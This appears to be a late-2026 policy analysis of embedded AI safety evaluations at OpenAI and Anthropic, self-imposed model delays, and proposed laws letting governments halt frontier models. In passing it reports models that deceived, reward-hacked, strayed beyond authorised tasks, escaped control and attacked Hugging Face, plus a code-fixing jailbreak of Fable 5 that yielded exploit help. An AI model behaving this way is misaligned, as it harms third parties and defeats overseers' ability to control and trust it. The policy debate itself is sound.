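| Openness about limits | In its November assessment, METR could disclose that redactions affected its findings | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

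Anthropic has no veto, which *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also emphasises. This is a real advantage, but it matters less if the company can remove the evidence. In the assessment of research speed, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of what mattered. METR's next reports will show whether "narrow" redactions remove less than those did. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

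The terms of outside assessments at OpenAI differ from group to group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading). The review is useful because OpenAI relies on such tests when deciding whether to release a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project, in which six Apollo staff are to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They plan to look at training, evaluations and the models' use inside the company, and to ask whether anyone could detect such attempts in a model's reasoning.

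NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI may be right, since the accord's wording is much looser than Altman's.

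In early December one of the evaluators, Apollo, also complained. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the assessment will leave out most of what Apollo planned, including the study of what models do when OpenAI's own staff use them. Several of the year's incidents happened during such internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports a further worry that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching any definitive finding.

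An inconclusive report could be worse than none if OpenAI were able to present it as clean. Apollo had evidently considered this risk, because it insisted on the right to describe its limits in public and called that right essential. The public knows about the dispute because an evaluator was free to talk about it three weeks into the work.

Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability is a weak point of both arrangements. When an evaluator's best evidence is internal data that nobody else may see, a second group cannot repeat the analysis unless the company gives it access too. METR's presence at both companies helps somewhat, since the same people can learn what each one measures, but it also makes the public dependent on a single nonprofit that needs both companies'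 goodwill.

### Delays the companies chose themselves

A company's own tests can also lead it to act against its commercial interest. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who is in charge of safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

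The same kinds of failure had led to the summer's incidents, so the tests were evidently measuring something relevant. The decision also put the developer at a disadvantage, because competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. It is the year's best evidence that a developer's internal standards can stop a launch without a government order. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

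Still, the public had to take the result largely on trust. A company that decides a model is not good enough gets little scrutiny, because outsiders have no product to test. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but outsiders could not compare it with the unreleased model to see whether it had fixed the problems or merely done better on the tests.

Anthropic, which had called on the industry in September to slow down, announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed legislation on the subject. Press accounts differ on whether the company postponed a release or a training run. Postponing a training run would do more to slow the acceleration that METR had measured, because if only the release is postponed, the company's researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

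## Proposals for who may stop a model

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their self-imposed delays whenever they like. Congress has never passed a law designed to let officials overrule them, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls to do so in June 2026. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would create a power to stop a model, and a report to California's governor had recommended such a power for the state. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made proposals. Most of the proposals would let someone act in an emergency, but they differ on how close a disaster must be and who decides whether it is that close.

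### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House in July. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department.

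The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The order could suspend both the model's development and its deployment (Transformer, *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*).

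Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. It adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, as a category of catastrophic risk. It also lets states pass stricter laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft in early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions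 against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this licensing system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does through its unpublished framework.

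Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the narrower AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. It could order a model slowed down instead of shut down, and a company could face a penalty of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Companies would also have to build the technical means to obey such an order.

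Senators tried to negotiate a bipartisan bill of their own. Their September draft included a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The override had been what the industry most wanted from any such bargain, but none of the three newest bills (FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR) would override stronger state laws.

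### California's report

On 18 November, Governor Newsom published a report that recommends going well beyond SB 53, which lets the state fine a developer but not stop a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the recommendations would give California the authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns if a catastrophe were imminent. Independent monitors would work in the laboratories.

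Officials could use a cap before anything had gone wrong, because it would limit a way of doing research, but they could order a shutdown only when disaster was close.

### How the powers compare

The table describes the main power to halt a model in each proposal, with the June order for comparison. The FRONTIER entry uses the July text. The last column is based on Amazon's finding alone, not the larger fears that officials attached to it.

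| Proposal | What would justify a halt | Who decides | Would the June finding be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | A national security concern that the letter did not explain | Commerce Secretary | It was |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | A "serious and immediate danger", or an unacceptable result in tests before release | Commerce Secretary | Arguable |
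| MONITOR Act | The model has no approval for release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | It might have delayed approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency in which a model could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security, after consulting others | Probably not |
| California's report | An imminent catastrophe | The state | No |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Imminent harm above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal government | No |

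The proposals also differ in who would produce the evidence. Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, private verifiers would do the assessments, so the quality of a decision would depend on firms whose business is assessing a handful of very rich companies. To limit this conflict of interest, the July text would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if it loses its independence or misses serious failures. Under SAFE, government staff would run the tests themselves, which avoids the conflict, but CAISI would need far more money and staff.

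A company facing a halt would care at least as much about how long it could last and who would hear an appeal. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process", but gives no time limit and names no court. These details could determine whether a company is protected in practice. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and an appeal that takes several months would come too late to end a halt that short. A better rule would make an order expire after a couple of weeks unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it.

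FRONTIER would at least make the standards public. Under the July text, Commerce would have to publish its proposed regulations and consider comments before adopting them, whereas the White House has kept its framework secret. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and justify any redactions. State attorneys general could also ask to receive some of the verifiers' reports and referrals, so they might learn of a warning that the Commerce Secretary had ignored.

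### The June jailbreak under the new rules

Suppose a request to "fix this code" again gets a public model to repair known or planted flaws and, in one case, to write an exploit that much weaker models can also write. Officials would have little basis for stopping the model under Anthropic's draft or California's report, because nothing in the finding suggests that a disaster is near.

FRONTIER is harder to apply. The July text counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that help from GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open model is available to everyone. But another clause excuses information that people can find elsewhere only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so officials could answer that rival chatbots don't count. SB 1047 had a similar rule for other covered models. A court might have to decide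 whether a company can defend its model by showing that competitors' models offer the same help.

Officials would have a better case if they based it on what the bypass implied. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's ability to write exploits, and an attacker with that ability could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. The two sides would then argue about whether the bypass made such an attack a "foreseeable and material" risk, as the bill requires. Anthropic and the government disagreed about much the same thing in June, but FRONTIER would give them a written test to argue over.

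The SAFE AI Act would probably make these disputes happen earlier. Government evaluators would have tested Fable 5 and could have asked for stronger safeguards before the public had access to it. If the jailbreak had appeared only after launch, the Commerce Secretary would have had to call it a serious and immediate danger in order to act. That would be hard to justify on the public evidence, though the phrase is vague enough that a determined official might try.

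The Kill Switch Act would offer a milder response than the June order, which took the model away from everyone. An order to slow a model down could limit the automated attempts that attackers use to find jailbreaks, while letting most customers keep working. That seems more proportionate to an uncertain finding.

A stricter test in a new law would not by itself prevent another order like the one in June. Export control is a separate power, so a Commerce Secretary who could not show an imminent catastrophe might use it to send another letter. For the new test to be effective, Congress would also have to limit that older power.

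### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Many AI safety advocates also criticised the draft.

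The numbers in the reported threshold are not unusually lenient, since FRONTIER's July text and SB 53 also refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The important difference seems to be that Anthropic's reported wording requires the harm itself to be imminent. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm can come later.

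Suppose testers conclude that a model has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in damage within the next year. The expected loss is $1 billion, and the risk is present today. An official could reasonably treat this as an imminent catastrophic risk under FRONTIER. Under Anthropic's draft, the official might have to wait for signs of a particular attack, which could come too late to prevent it.

That is difficult to reconcile with the company's public statements. In June it argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the development of frontier models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Its reason was recursive self-improvement. Such a pause would be a precaution against models that do not exist yet, so it would be hard to justify under a threshold of imminent harm.

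The draft's high threshold is defensible. One official acting alone under time pressure should perhaps need strong proof, whereas a pause agreed by several companies or governments can rest on weaker evidence because more people have to be convinced. Anthropic has also seen how an official can use a loosely defined power. But it would benefit commercially from a rule that makes halts very rare, and Hashim concluded that it had put its business interests first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called again for legislation in an essay published on 30 November with the company's announcement of a delay.

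Hashim's claim that the draft could make a halt harder than it is now is plausible, but depends on how a court would read the draft. Judges sometimes infer that when Congress writes a specific rule for a problem, officials may not use a general one instead. If Anthropic's threshold became law, a company could argue that Commerce may no longer use export controls for risks below that threshold.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

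On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also published a proposal for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

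Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

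If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would require new safeguards if the score fell below a set value.

The measure is easy to calculate, and a developer can track it during training. It is also less likely to stop distinguishing between the best models than a test such as Cybench, which can become too easy for them.

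Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it far better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different dangers.

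Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company could probably keep a model within a limit by adjusting it to predict the test passages badly while preserving its other skills.

The last objection is that, even if nobody cheated, a limit on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would still be unrestricted. This training can teach models to exploit flaws in how they are graded, and it would be unfortunate to encourage it after a summer in which agents pursued their tasks recklessly.

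These objections make perplexity a poor sole basis for a limit, though it might still help as one measure among several. The SAFE AI Act has a similar problem, because CAISI could not limit the growth of capabilities without deciding how to measure them. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check. Hashim and colleagues mention one such limit, a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may use for research and development.

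An input limit would have to be severe to slow progress much. Under the square-root formula that Cotra applied to METR's findings, a company that had to halve the computing power for its experiments would still improve its algorithms at about 71% of the earlier rate. Halving the rate would require cutting computing power by three-quarters, and a fourfold increase in AI labour would cancel the effect of that cut. Research may depend more on experiments than the formula assumes, in which case a limit would slow progress more.

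OpenAI's plan is an agreement between companies, so it also leaves open who would enforce it if a company broke it. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may need protection from antitrust law.

### The case against a power to block models

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the main industry campaign group, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation, arguing that it protects established companies and helps China. The group wants one federal law to override state laws. Its largest funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave it $25 million, although he has now asked for limits on OpenAI and its competitors.

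The argument about China is strongest against long or frequent halts. An American order does not apply to a Chinese laboratory, which can continue its research and offer its models to customers who lost access to an American one. A halt of two or three weeks would only slightly shorten a lead measured in months. A licensing system that delayed every major model by two months could shorten it much more, particularly if the delays also kept new models from the researchers who use them to build the next ones.

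The July text of FRONTIER partly addresses the complaint about established companies. It requires only the very largest developers to have a verifier, so a start-up would avoid the main expense while it was small. Licensing under the MONITOR Act could be a greater burden for a newcomer, because the company would need permission before it could earn anything from its first advanced model.

Developers of open-weight models have the more basic objection that a duty to be able to switch a model off might be impossible for them to meet, because they do not control downloaded copies. A cautious regulator would also have a reason to block an open model before release on weaker evidence than it would need for a closed one. FRONTIER's July text already treats the release of weights as a change that calls for a new risk assessment. Supporters of the power can reply that a mistake with an open model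 is the hardest to correct, but that caution would hurt the developer even if the model was harmless.

Political abuse seems the most serious worry after the events of 2026. FRONTIER and SAFE would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department restricted Fable 5 without explaining why. In August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its views. A president could use a halt to hurt a company, since even a short one drives customers away. FRONTIER's July text would also provide little independence within the department, because the Secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers.

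However, rejecting these bills would leave in place the power that officials used in June, which has fewer limits and is hard to challenge in court. A new law could require officials to give written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a judge. Whether it would reduce the danger of abuse depends on those provisions and on what Congress does about export controls.

More than one authority could also have the power to stop a model. If Congress leaves stronger state laws in place and California adopts its report, Commerce could clear a model and California could then order the developer to shut it down. Several leading developers are based in California and may find it hard to withdraw a model only there.

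### The case that the proposals are too weak

Other critics think the powers would come too late. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, Claude Opus 4 had been out for a month and no model had completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network.

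Some researchers expect decisive changes before then. Paul Christiano, quoted by Hashim and colleagues in November, put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "something like a one-third" on the current path, and thought somebody would probably have to slow the process down. On that view, a bill that needs a year and a half to work could come too late.

The emergency powers are also hard to invoke. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that under FRONTIER's July text the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. A model's escape from its developer's control is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, but an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack, which helped prompt these bills, killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Officials could have halted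 the models only by arguing that the escape showed a risk of something much worse.

The July text would also let Commerce raise the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by regulation but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing would stay outside the law until Congress changed it. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for a similar gap.

A power to block releases also does little about models that a company is still testing or using itself, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would address these models better than a licence for public release, because it requires tests before internal use and could limit automated research. But those tests would need to be well isolated, since badly isolated tests caused several of the year's break-ins.

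A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a permanent ban, officials would not have to prove an emergency, but they would still need to recognise superintelligence before a company finished building it. They would therefore face the measurement problem that Kaplan raised about perplexity. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

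### What the new Congress and California plan to do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Ed Markey joked that they would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Future committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, among other subjects. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would call the companies' chief executives before Congress (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Even if no bill passes, subpoenas could reveal much of what the companies and the administration have withheld.

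Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver rules for AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the Democrats' win makes strong legislation much more likely. What voters wanted was less clear than either suggests. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but when an earlier New York Times and Siena poll let people name their most important issue, fewer than 0.5% named either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over AI because it won with many different kinds of candidate and little agreement on the subject.

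The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any bill that passes will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Even with every Democrat's vote, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Only one of the three newest bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor. The administration has also preferred its own arrangements. In early December the White House's SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

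California could move sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said on 19 November that he would work with the legislature from January to put the report's recommendations into effect. Hashim and colleagues think such a law could pass early in 2027. But an ordinary law passed that year would not take effect until January 2028. To let the state stop a model before then, legislators would have to pass the bill as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.
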